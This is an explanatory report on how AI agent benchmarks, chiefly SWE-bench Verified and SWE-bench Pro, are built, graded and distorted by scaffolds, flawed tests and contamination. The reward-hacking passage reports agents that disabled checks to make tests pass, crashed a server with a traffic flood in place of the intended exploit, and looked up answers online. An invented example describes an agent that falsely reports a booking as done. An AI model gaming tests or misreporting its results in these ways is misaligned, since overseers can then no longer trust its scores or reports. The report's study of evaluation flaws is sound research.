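# Measuring AI agents on multi-step tasks and on single-patch coding benchmarks

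## What a benchmark score for an AI agent consists of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed grading method, which lets researchers compare AI systems with one another and over time. Early benchmarks for large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) were mostly exams, in which a script checked the model's answers against a key. Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are language models that work in a loop. An agent chooses an action, such as running a command or clicking a button, receives the result, and chooses again until it stops or runs out of budget.

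Agent benchmarks come in two kinds. In a single-patch benchmark, the agent receives a code repository (the files of a software project) and a description of one problem, usually a bug, and must write a patch, meaning one change to the code. In a multi-step benchmark, the agent must carry out a chain of linked actions that alter something along the way, such as a shop's order records, the files on a desktop computer or a half-built program. The headline figure for both kinds is usually the percentage of tasks passed, which depends on quite a lot besides the model, though people tend to read it as a fact about the model.

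### The parts of an evaluation

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows all the parts of a benchmark score. The page documents the research organisation's own runs of a popular bug-fixing benchmark. Each *task* consists of a bug report from a real Python project and the project's code from before the fix. The *environment* is a container, which works like a small, isolated Linux computer, and it has no internet access. Epoch AI deletes the project's history from after the bug report because it contains the human fix.

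The *scaffold* is the software around the model. It supplies the prompt, a command line and two file-editing tools, and reports the remaining budget after every turn. That budget is the *limit*: two million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), plus twenty million that the model re-reads from a cache. An agent that crosses the limit must submit whatever it has done so far. The *grader* is a set of unit tests, short programs that run a piece of the code and check the result. The *scoring rule* is the share of tasks whose tests all pass, calculated over the 484 of 500 tasks that run reliably on Epoch AI's machines.

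In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits together and re-ran key models. The same models scored significantly higher.

The scaffold probably matters most. Epoch AI reported in a newsletter essay that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Vals AI's leaderboard for the same benchmark lists OpenAI's GPT 5.5 at 82.6% with a minimal scaffold that offers only a command line, 76.4% with OpenAI's own coding product, Codex, and 76.2% with a scaffold from the company Factory. These results suggest that a more elaborate scaffold isn't always better. Memory settings can also affect the score. Engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, point out that if a container's guaranteed memory equals its hard limit, a brief spike can kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

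*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) expresses a score as S(m, c, j), the reward that model m earns when it runs in scaffold c and scorer j grades it. A leaderboard fixes c and j, varies m, and presents the result as a property of m alone.

Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case in their own benchmark, where the agent had to download trade records page by page from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit a clean set. Two frontier models, Kimi and Claude, both scored 97.5, while a fixed script without a language model scored 96.8. The scaffold handled the retries, paging, de-duplication and submission, so the models had almost nothing to decide. The scorer also checked only the form of the submission, so it gave invented records the same mark as correct ones. When they left those decisions to the model and compared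 the records with the true ones, eight models that had previously scored about the same received scores ranging from zero to 0.974.

They treat a score as a fact about the model only if the model actually makes every decision the benchmark claims to measure (D<sub>claimed</sub> ⊆ D<sub>model</sub>). If it doesn't, the benchmark's designers can let the model make those decisions or relabel the score as the performance of a whole system. Relabelling is sensible for many purposes, since a company that buys an agent also buys the scaffold.

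Graders vary as much as scaffolds do. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts them into code, language models and people. Code is cheap to run and gives the same result every time, but it can fail a valid answer that the programmer did not foresee. A language model handles open-ended work better, but someone has to check its grades against human grades. Human experts are slow and expensive.

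The same agent can get very different scores under different scoring rules, because its results vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose an agent succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, which researchers write as pass@3, is about 98%. Its chance of succeeding all three times, written as pass^3, is about 42%.

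### What "single-patch" refers to

Today's systems usually search the repository, open files, reproduce the bug, edit, run the code and edit again, although the term "single-patch" can suggest that the model reads the bug report and writes a fix in one go. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) covers 8,649 bug-fixing runs with a minimal scaffold, in which the agents took 36.6 steps on average. Of the 3,068 runs that failed, 820 had reached a 75-step limit, so some of them might have succeeded with a higher limit.

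In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested models with and without the agent loop. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, fixed 31% of a sample of 100 bugs as an agent. When the researchers instead put every file that needed changing into a single prompt of 64,000 tokens and asked for the patch in one reply, it fixed none. Many of the single-reply patches had wrong line numbers or referred to files that did not exist.

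Raju and colleagues deliberately lengthened the prompt, whereas an agent's whole conversation typically stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, so the long input may account for some of the sharp drop in performance. Stronger models would presumably do better in a single reply. Still, a model's score with an agent loop is poor evidence of what it can do without one.

"Single-patch" describes what the agent delivers and the grader grades, but it does not fix the number of steps or the amount of work. According to *SWE-Touch* (2026), the reference solution to a task changes an average of 13.3 lines of code in SWE-bench Verified and 730.2 in DeepSWE, a harder single-patch benchmark. The unfinished runs used in *SWE-Residual* (2026) had a median of 134 steps on DeepSWE and 24 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs such as building the Linux kernel from source, so classifying benchmarks by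 step count would wrongly make DeepSWE the more multi-step of the two.

A better way to tell the two kinds of benchmark apart is by whether the agent can undo its mistakes. A bug-fixing agent works on a private copy of the project, and the grader tests only the final code, so the agent can break the copy, restore it and start again without losing points. In most multi-step benchmarks, the agent is graded on the state in which it leaves the environment, and some actions there can't be undone, such as sending an email or paying for a ticket.

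Feedback also tends to come sooner in code than on websites. A broken program often crashes within seconds, and most projects include tests that the agent can run, even though the grader's tests stay hidden. On a website, a wrong choice on the first page may cause no visible problem until the last.

The goals in a task can also depend on each other. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a task is a series of large requests on one codebase. Each request starts from the code that the agent wrote for the previous ones, so a careless design in the first can make the last much harder. This dependence is different from the amount of work in a task. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the research organisation METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could do them in parallel.

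Many multi-step benchmarks also give the agent a screen instead of text. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains that a web page's underlying structure contains information that the pixels can obscure, while a screenshot shows visual relationships that the structure leaves out. The agent has to reconcile the two while the page changes. These differences don't hold for every benchmark, and Multi-step SWE, for example, is entirely code.

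### A bug fix and a travel booking

The first of two invented tasks is a bug report about a small calendar library, in which adding one month to 31 January causes a crash instead of giving the last day of February. The agent has the library's code and a command line. After it submits a patch, the grader runs hidden tests of the repaired behaviour and the library's old tests.

In the second task, the agent must book the cheapest direct flights from Lisbon to Vienna on 14 May and back on 17 May, and enter both in the traveller's calendar. It works from screenshots, with a mouse and keyboard. When it stops, a script looks up the reservation in the airline's database and the entries in the calendar.

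| Task | What happens | What the grader finds | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bug fix | The patch cures the crash but breaks leap years | An old test now fails | Fail |
| Bug fix | The patch handles 31 January as a special case and leaves 31 March broken | All tests pass, because none tries March | Pass, wrongly |
| Bug fix | The patch is right, but a hidden test calls a helper function by a name that the report never mentioned | An error before the test even starts | Fail, wrongly |
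| Booking | The agent picks April on the first screen and does everything else correctly | A reservation for the wrong date | Fail |
| Booking | The payment page hangs and the agent pays twice | The right reservation, and a second one | Depends on whether the script counts reservations |
| Booking | The session expires and the agent reports success anyway | No reservation | Fail |
| Booking | The airline withdraws the fare in the answer key, and the agent books the next cheapest | A reservation that does not match the key | Fail, wrongly |

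The helper-function case is like a real task described in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, although the bug report gives no hint of that name. The expired session resembles an example from Anthropic, in which a flight-booking agent can end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

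Wrong verdicts are common enough to matter. Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 attempts that five web and desktop benchmarks had marked as failures, and judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. In most of these cases, the agent had met the goal but the grader rejected the result; in the rest, the task was broken. They examined only failures, so the figure excludes any undeserved passes.

The April mistake in the table shows why long chains of steps are hard. If each of thirty steps goes right 99% of the time and the agent never repairs an error, the chain succeeds about 74% of the time. At 95% per step, that drops to 21%. Real agents catch some of their errors, so noticing and recovering from them is a large part of what multi-step benchmarks test.

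### Human time, actions, running time and success rate

A "long" task can mean several things. *Human time* is how long a skilled person needs for the task, and is used to measure difficulty. It is less reliable than it sounds. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that METR had engineers attempt four bugs that annotators had estimated would take under fifteen minutes each. The engineers needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four bugs is a very small sample, and the engineers may not have known the code, whereas the annotators were estimating for someone who did.

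The *number of actions* is how many times the agent repeats its loop. It depends on the tools, because one command can rewrite fifty files while one click opens a single menu. *Running time* is the time that elapses while the agent works, and it depends heavily on the scaffold and on the speed of the computers that serve the model. On Vals AI's leaderboard, GPT 5.5 averages about seven minutes per bug in the minimal scaffold and under two minutes in Codex.

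People most often confuse human time with running time, largely because of METR's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured in human time, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. A five-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people five hours, not to how long the agent works. METR (2026) described the measure as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace at a 50% success rate. When agents succeed at a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people do, in large part because they take fewer actions.

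The *success rate* means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks were. GPT 5.5 fixed 82.6% of the 500 bugs in the minimal scaffold. According to Vals AI's figures, it fixed 92% of the bugs estimated to take a human under fifteen minutes, 81% of those estimated to take between fifteen minutes and an hour, and 50% of those estimated to take between one and four hours. Only 45 of the bugs have estimates above one hour. The same agent would have scored noticeably lower on a benchmark with a larger share of these bugs.

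### Contamination, saturation, construct validity and reward hacking

*Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a snippet of one bug report for the Django web framework, and the model reproduced the Django developers' fix, including the exact condition in the code.

*Saturation* occurs when the top systems score so close to the ceiling that a benchmark can no longer separate them. The ceiling may be lower than 100%, as with MMLU, a general-knowledge exam in which about 6.5% of the questions contain errors (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU since 2024, and differences that small could be noise.

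*Construct validity* is how well a score measures the ability that people take it to measure. One kind of evidence for it is whether the score correlates with an outside standard, such as performance in actual use. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls this criterion validity. METR (2026) tried a check of this sort in March 2026, asking four maintainers of open-source projects to review patches that had passed the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of the patches.

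*Reward hacking* is getting a passing grade without doing the task as intended. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the centre's past evaluation records and found agents that had disabled checks in a program to make its tests pass. On one internal security benchmark, in at least 4.8% of the recorded runs, the agent succeeded by crashing the target server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the intended weakness. Hamin and Edelman also found agents that had looked up a solution online during the test. They call this "solution contamination", although the agent gets the answer from its environment, and the answer need not have been in the training data.

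## SWE-bench Verified: fixing one reported bug with one patch

After its release in August 2024, SWE-bench Verified became a standard figure in announcements of new AI models. Its 500 tasks are a screened subset of the larger SWE-bench, which a mostly Princeton-based group released in October 2023. In older coding tests such as HumanEval, models mostly had to write short, self-contained programs. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) wanted problems that required a model to navigate a large codebase, so they took them from the public records of real projects.

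### How a merged pull request becomes a task

On GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code, users report bugs or ask for features by opening an *issue*. A developer can then send a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers review and merge if they accept it. A merged pull request that resolves an issue therefore provides most of what a benchmark task needs: a description of the problem, the code before the fix, and a solution that the maintainers accepted. If the developer also added tests, the benchmark can use them to grade other solutions.

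Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from twelve popular projects, including the web framework Django, the machine-learning library scikit-learn and the documentation generator Sphinx. They selected the 11,407 that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran each one's tests before and after applying the human fix. They kept the 2,294 tasks whose code installed and ran and in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

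The before-and-after runs also sort the tests into two groups:

- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place. They stand in for the issue: a patch that makes them pass counts as having solved it.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the human fix. They are there to catch a patch that solves the issue and breaks something else.

To grade a patch, a script resets the project to its old state, installs it, adds the human developer's tests, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. The patch must pass every test in both groups to get any credit, and a test that doesn't run counts as a failure.

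This rule is strict, but it rests on fairly limited evidence. In 60% of the tasks, there is only one fail-to-pass test to check whether the patch solved the issue. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests, but Brand and Denain point out that the grader runs only the test files that the original pull request touched. A patch can still pass if it breaks a part of the project that those files don't test.

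### One task from issue to grade

Sphinx, a documentation generator, has an extension called Napoleon, whose `napoleon_use_param` setting changes how it formats function parameters. In the task `sphinx-doc__sphinx-8713`, a user reports that Napoleon formats the "Other Parameters" section wrongly when this setting is on. The report includes the code the user suspects and an example that reproduces the problem.

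Jimenez and colleagues gave this task to SWE-Llama, an open model they had trained to write patches. They made the task easier than usual by including in the prompt all 1,558 lines of the files that the human developer had edited. The model had no agent loop and had to write its patch in one reply.

SWE-Llama edited the right function, `_parse_other_parameters_section`, but its patch made the function behave as though the setting were always on. The human fix checks the setting first. One hidden test generates documentation with the setting off, and with SWE-Llama's patch the output doesn't match the expected text. The test fails, so the task counts as unsolved, even though the patch probably fixed the problem the user reported.

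The verdict seems right, because merging this patch would have changed the output for everyone who had the setting off. An agent with a command line could have generated the documentation both ways and noticed the difference.

### What the Verified subset changed

In other tasks the grader failed patches that deserved to pass. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one from scikit-learn, in which a user reports that a text-processing function ignores its `copy` option. The project's developers had decided to retire the option instead of making the obvious repair, which was to make it work. The hidden test checks for a deprecation warning in the exact words they agreed on in the pull request discussion. A model that sees only the issue has almost no chance of producing that wording.

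OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team to remove such tasks. It hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers reviewing each. They graded, on a scale from 0 to 3, how underspecified the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question, or if it had another major problem.

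Under this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had underspecified issues and 61.1% had unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in all. It admitted that the rule was probably too strict and removed some good tasks too. It kept as many of the harder remaining tasks as possible, then added others at random to reach 500. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team also moved the grading into containers, because faulty installations had caused correct patches to fail.

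GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved 16% of the original benchmark with its best scaffold and 33.2% of Verified. Verified contains a larger share of quick fixes, which could explain some of the increase. But scores also rose among tasks of the same estimated difficulty, as we would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks from every difficulty level.

The difficulty estimates are the same developers' guesses of how long an experienced engineer would need to work out and write each fix. The counts below follow from OpenAI's figures, and Brand and Denain calculated the average size of the human-written fixes.

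| Estimated human time | Tasks | Share of the 500 | Average lines changed in the human fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | Under 1% | – |

An estimated 91% of the tasks would take a person less than an hour, compared with 77.8% in the original SWE-bench. The few bugs that METR timed suggest that these estimates are low, but even if they were doubled, most of the tasks would still be small. Brand and Denain attribute the small size of the tasks to how they were chosen. Merged pull requests that come with their own tests tend to be small, isolated fixes, and the screening then removed issues whose scope was unclear.

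The range of code is narrow too. Django supplies nearly half of the tasks, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain cite an analysis by Amazon that classed 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The best model in the original 2023 experiments, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the full benchmark. Only 43% of its replies were patches that could be applied to the code. The low score was partly a result of the set-up. The average project has 438,000 lines of code, far more than Claude 2 could read, so a keyword search picked the files to put in the prompt. With prompts of 27,000 tokens, the search missed every file that needed editing in almost half of the tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues put the right files in the prompt, Claude 2's score rose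 to only 4.8%.

Scaffolds that let the model search and run the code did much better. According to the SWE-bench website, a scaffold called SWE-agent reached 12.47% on the full benchmark in March 2024. On Verified, GPT-4o scored 33.2% in August 2024, and mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of 100 lines of Python, reached 65% in July 2025. OpenAI reports that the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026.

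Scores jumped in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview averaged 93.9% over five runs, up from 80.8% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Both scores come from a web summary of Anthropic's system card (the technical report that accompanies a model), where they appear under the heading *SWE-bench*. In June the testing company Vals AI measured 95% for a newer Anthropic model and reported it in *Claude Fable 5* (2026).

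How much of this rise is due to scaffolds? In the early days, a great deal. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 tasks, ranged from 2.7% with an early search-based scaffold to 28.3% with one called CodeR. That is a tenfold difference with the same model. Brand and Denain collected later examples on Verified:

| Model | Lower score | Higher score |
| --- | --- | --- |
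| GPT-4o | 23% (SWE-agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% (standard) | 70.2% (custom) |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% (Epoch AI's tools) | 57.6% (Agentless) |

The DeepSeek gap is a reason not to compare scores from different sources. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to call the tools they were offered, which ended the run, and that developers tune their models for some scaffolds more than others.

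Still, the scaffold seems to matter less as models improve. Early scaffolds did jobs that the models couldn't do reliably, such as finding the right file or writing a patch in the correct format. By July 2025, a model running in a scaffold of 100 lines of Python scored about twice as high as GPT-4o had with the best scaffold available a year earlier, and most of that difference must come from the models. The SWE-bench website now compares models by running all of them in mini-SWE-agent. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed a fresh run of this kind because most published scores come from the companies that make the models.

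### OpenAI's audit of the hard tasks

The slow progress before Mythos Preview led OpenAI to question whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It selected the 138 tasks that o3, one of its older reasoning models, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. In February 2026, OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, had flaws in the tests or description that made the tasks extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

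The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test so narrow that it required a specific detail of the human fix. The `get_annotation` task from the previous section has this flaw. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to exclude tasks whose tests call a function that only the human fix introduces, but their filter missed this one, and so did OpenAI's three annotators.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the task description didn't mention. For example, a pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task description covers only one of these issues, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had assorted problems.

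OpenAI also tested whether models had memorised the tasks. For every task in Verified, it had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts to draw out what they remembered. Because GPT-5 could see the human fix, another model checked the cases of strong contamination to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced details they could hardly have guessed. GPT-5.2 recited the Django fix, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word from a fix to the astronomy library Astropy. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the patch, including the correct line numbers.

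This is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions. It is weaker evidence about their scores, because OpenAI published examples but not how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall.

The two problems make each other worse. OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and decided to implement it. A task with an unfair test is nearly unsolvable unless the model has seen the answer, which makes it much easier. For this reason OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with larger patches. Epoch AI now labels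 Verified "Flawed" on its results page.

The audit's 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI examined, which were ones that a strong model kept failing. Unfair tests are one of the main reasons a strong model would keep failing, so the audited tasks include a higher share of flawed ones than the full benchmark does. o3 consistently passed the other 362 tasks, so their tests can't be rejecting every reasonable solution. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover those 362.

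In 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated that only 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed. Like OpenAI, they started from hard tasks. They read 40 of those that none of the five leading systems had solved, judged 14 invalid and extrapolated. OpenAI reviewed more tasks and had many more reviewers, so its estimate is probably better. Neither estimate is good evidence of how many tests are too lenient. A test that accepts wrong patches makes a task easier, so most such tests should be among the 362 tasks that OpenAI left out.

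### Scores above the supposed ceiling

Claude Mythos Preview fails about 30 tasks in an average run, so it must pass at least 50 of the 82 flawed tasks. If those tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion of the audit raised this point and concluded that the tasks must be solvable.

There are several possible explanations. OpenAI described the tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be solvable, and a very capable model may be better at guessing what a developer would have named a function or which related bugs the developer would have fixed at the same time. The reviewers may have been too harsh on some tasks, or the model may have memorized the answers.

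To check for memorization, Anthropic had a Claude model estimate the probability that each patch came from memory. Anthropic then removed every task flagged for any of the compared models and recalculated the scores. At the reference threshold, which removed 8% to 15% of the tasks, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points on any of three versions of SWE-bench. On Verified, the lead was 13.1 points before the removal and at least 9.6 points after it.

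So memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the jump from one model to the next. The check is weaker evidence about the scores themselves, since both models may have learned from the same public code without reproducing it verbatim. Anthropic's data are also consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some hard problems that the older models couldn't solve.

Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, replied to the audit in the same Hacker News discussion. He agreed that Verified was saturated at 93.9%, but said that any model below that level "still has more room for growth". This seems right for large differences. A model at 70% solves 150 more tasks than a model at 40%, and the 82 flawed tasks can't account for that gap. But they could easily decide the order of two models at 82% and 86%. Press also said that two sister benchmarks were unsaturated: SWE-bench Multilingual, which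 covers nine programming languages, and SWE-bench Multimodal, whose issues include images. Mythos Preview scored 87.3% and 59% on them, respectively.

### What maintainers thought of passing patches

METR looked at patches that pass the tests but that a project wouldn't want, whereas OpenAI's audit dealt mainly with good patches that fail. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written patches as if they were ordinary pull requests. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

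The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR asked them to overlook missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write any, which made the review a little easier to pass than a real one.

METR also mixed in 47 of the original human fixes. The projects had already merged all of them, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. Reviewers evidently differ in taste, and some rejections are noise. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so most of the disagreement was over minor changes. To adjust for these rejections, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so an acceptance rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%.

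Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Across the three projects, the adjusted gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. The result barely changed when METR used a softer standard, counting a patch as good if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

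Some of the rejected patches were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not properly fix the issue, which is less surprising given how few tests check the fix itself. The mix of problems varied by model. Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They accepted hardly any more from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Opus's failures more often involved only code quality. GPT-5 did notably worse on code quality than the Claude models.

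METR also checked for the opposite error, in which the tests reject a patch that maintainers would merge. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 tasks, and found this error in only one task. The result seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, which may be because the samples are very different. OpenAI studied only tasks that o3 kept failing, while METR's 27 tasks came from a pilot and a later spot check, and weaker models fail many tasks whose tests are fair.

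The study's biggest limitation is that the agents got only one attempt. A human developer whose pull request isn't good enough usually gets comments and revises it, and the human patches may well have gone through that process before being merged. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems and doesn't claim that the agents are incapable of writing mergeable code.

The review was also somewhat artificial, because the issues were old and the maintainers worked without the automated checks that normally run on a pull request. They may also have recognised some of the human fixes. All the AI patches came from a single scaffold, which Epoch AI has since replaced with a better one. The newest model included was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released well before any model passed 90%, so the share of rejected patches could be quite different today.

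METR reports only weak evidence that the benchmark increasingly overstates the models' ability. Scores under maintainer review rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than scores under the tests, but this difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, among only the models that were the best of their time. The evidence that scores are lower under maintainer review is much stronger. This gap is also large when METR converts it into human time. The length of the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes half the time falls from about 50 minutes under the tests to about 8 minutes under maintainer review.

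### What the rise from 2% to over 90% shows

The early rise in scores is hard to interpret because several things changed at once. Between Claude 2's 1.96% and GPT-4o's 33.2%, the models improved, agents replaced single replies, and OpenAI replaced the set of tasks, a change that alone doubled GPT-4o's score.

The tasks have stayed the same since August 2024, while the best score rose from 33% to over 90% in less than two years. Better scaffolds can't explain most of that gain, because mini-SWE-agent did well with a minimal scaffold. Memorisation must have helped somewhat, especially with the highest scores, which require passing dozens of tasks that OpenAI considers unfair. No one can reliably estimate how much it helped from the published evidence.

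## SWE-bench Pro: larger patches and the same kind of grading

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, released the previous September by Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. Pro's tasks need much larger patches than Verified's, and many involve adding features instead of fixing bugs, but hidden tests still determine whether a patch passes. Less than five months after recommending Pro, OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

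### What Scale AI changed

In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier benchmarks mainly because the code was probably in the models' training data and many tasks were trivial. Of the 500 tasks in Verified, 161 need a change of only one or two lines. The team excluded such small edits from Pro, where the reference solutions change an average of 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, about eight times as many lines as in Verified. The researchers say the tasks may take a professional hours to days, but they don't report timing anyone.

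The tasks come from 41 codebases in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Each open-source codebase supplies roughly 50 to 100 tasks, and the commercial ones supply about 15 on average, so no single project dominates as Django does in Verified.

| Set | Tasks | Source | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale AI keeps them private, to check later for overfitting to the public set |
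| Commercial | 276 | 18 codebases bought from startups | Scale AI keeps the code private and publishes the scores |

The open-source projects all have copyleft licences such as the GPL, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. It's a fairly weak safeguard, much weaker than the commercial set's, because the code is still public and a company can download it.

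Scale AI built the tasks from pairs of consecutive commits (saved versions of a project) where the later commit fixes a bug or adds a feature. Commit messages often have too little detail to serve as instructions, so people rewrote them into a problem statement, a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests call.

One task comes from Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalogue. The agent must add Google Books as a back-up source of book data. The requirements give the name of the function to write, `stage_from_google_books`, and specify that the code should log a warning and skip the book if Google returns more than one match. This detail is meant to prevent the `get_annotation` problem in Verified, where the tests used a name that the agent could not have known.

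As before, a patch must pass both the fail-to-pass and the pass-to-pass tests. Reviewers removed tests that they considered irrelevant or too broad. Even so, passing the tests depends heavily on the added instructions. When Deng and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the problem statement, its score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternatives. The requirements also specify parts of the design that the agent would otherwise have to work out, which could account for some of the drop.

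### The rise from 23.3% to 80.3%

The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Morph (2026), a company that sells tools for coding agents, lists a later score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026.

Part of the rise comes from looser limits. Deng and colleagues capped GPT-5 at 50 turns of the agent loop and $2 per task in the runs that scored 23.3%. On a higher reasoning setting, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under the same caps and never submitted a patch in 73% of its failed runs. Without the caps, the same model scored 41.8%, about 16 points higher.

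The highest scores also come from developers who chose their own scaffolds. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists Scale AI's own runs, but it lacks many of the newest models. The best result there is 61.5%, from Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, measured the scaffold's effect in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in a scaffold with only a command line and 54.7% in Codex, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini gained more from Codex, rising from 38.3% to 50.7%.

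### Why models score lower than on Verified

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on Verified in Anthropic's tests. On Pro, it scored 53.4% in Anthropic's tests, 51.9% in Scale AI's tests with mini-SWE-agent, and 56.7% in CAIS's tests with its command-line scaffold. Scale AI and CAIS used different set-ups from the one Anthropic used for Verified, but the three Pro scores are within 5 points of each other, so the scaffold is unlikely to explain most of the gap of 24 to 29 points between Verified and Pro.

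Models score lower on Pro partly because its tasks are harder, so Morph is wrong to call this kind of gap the cleanest measure of how much Verified overstates ability. Even within Verified, GPT 5.5 did much worse on bugs estimated to take one to four hours to fix than on quick ones, and the human fixes for those longer bugs are only about half the size of the average fix in Pro. Deng and colleagues found that success within Pro falls sharply as the number of files to change goes up. Pro also adds languages in which some models do worse than in Python, and its broken tests lower the scores further.

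The public set is not free of contamination either. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites caveats from two model launches. OpenAI attached a note about "evidence of memorization" to GPT-5.5's Pro score, and Anthropic disclosed that its memorisation checks had flagged some problems in both Pro and Verified.

The commercial set gives a better idea of how models do on unfamiliar code. Scale AI ran three leading models in the same scaffold on both sets, and Morph lists the results:

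| Model | Public set | Commercial set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% |

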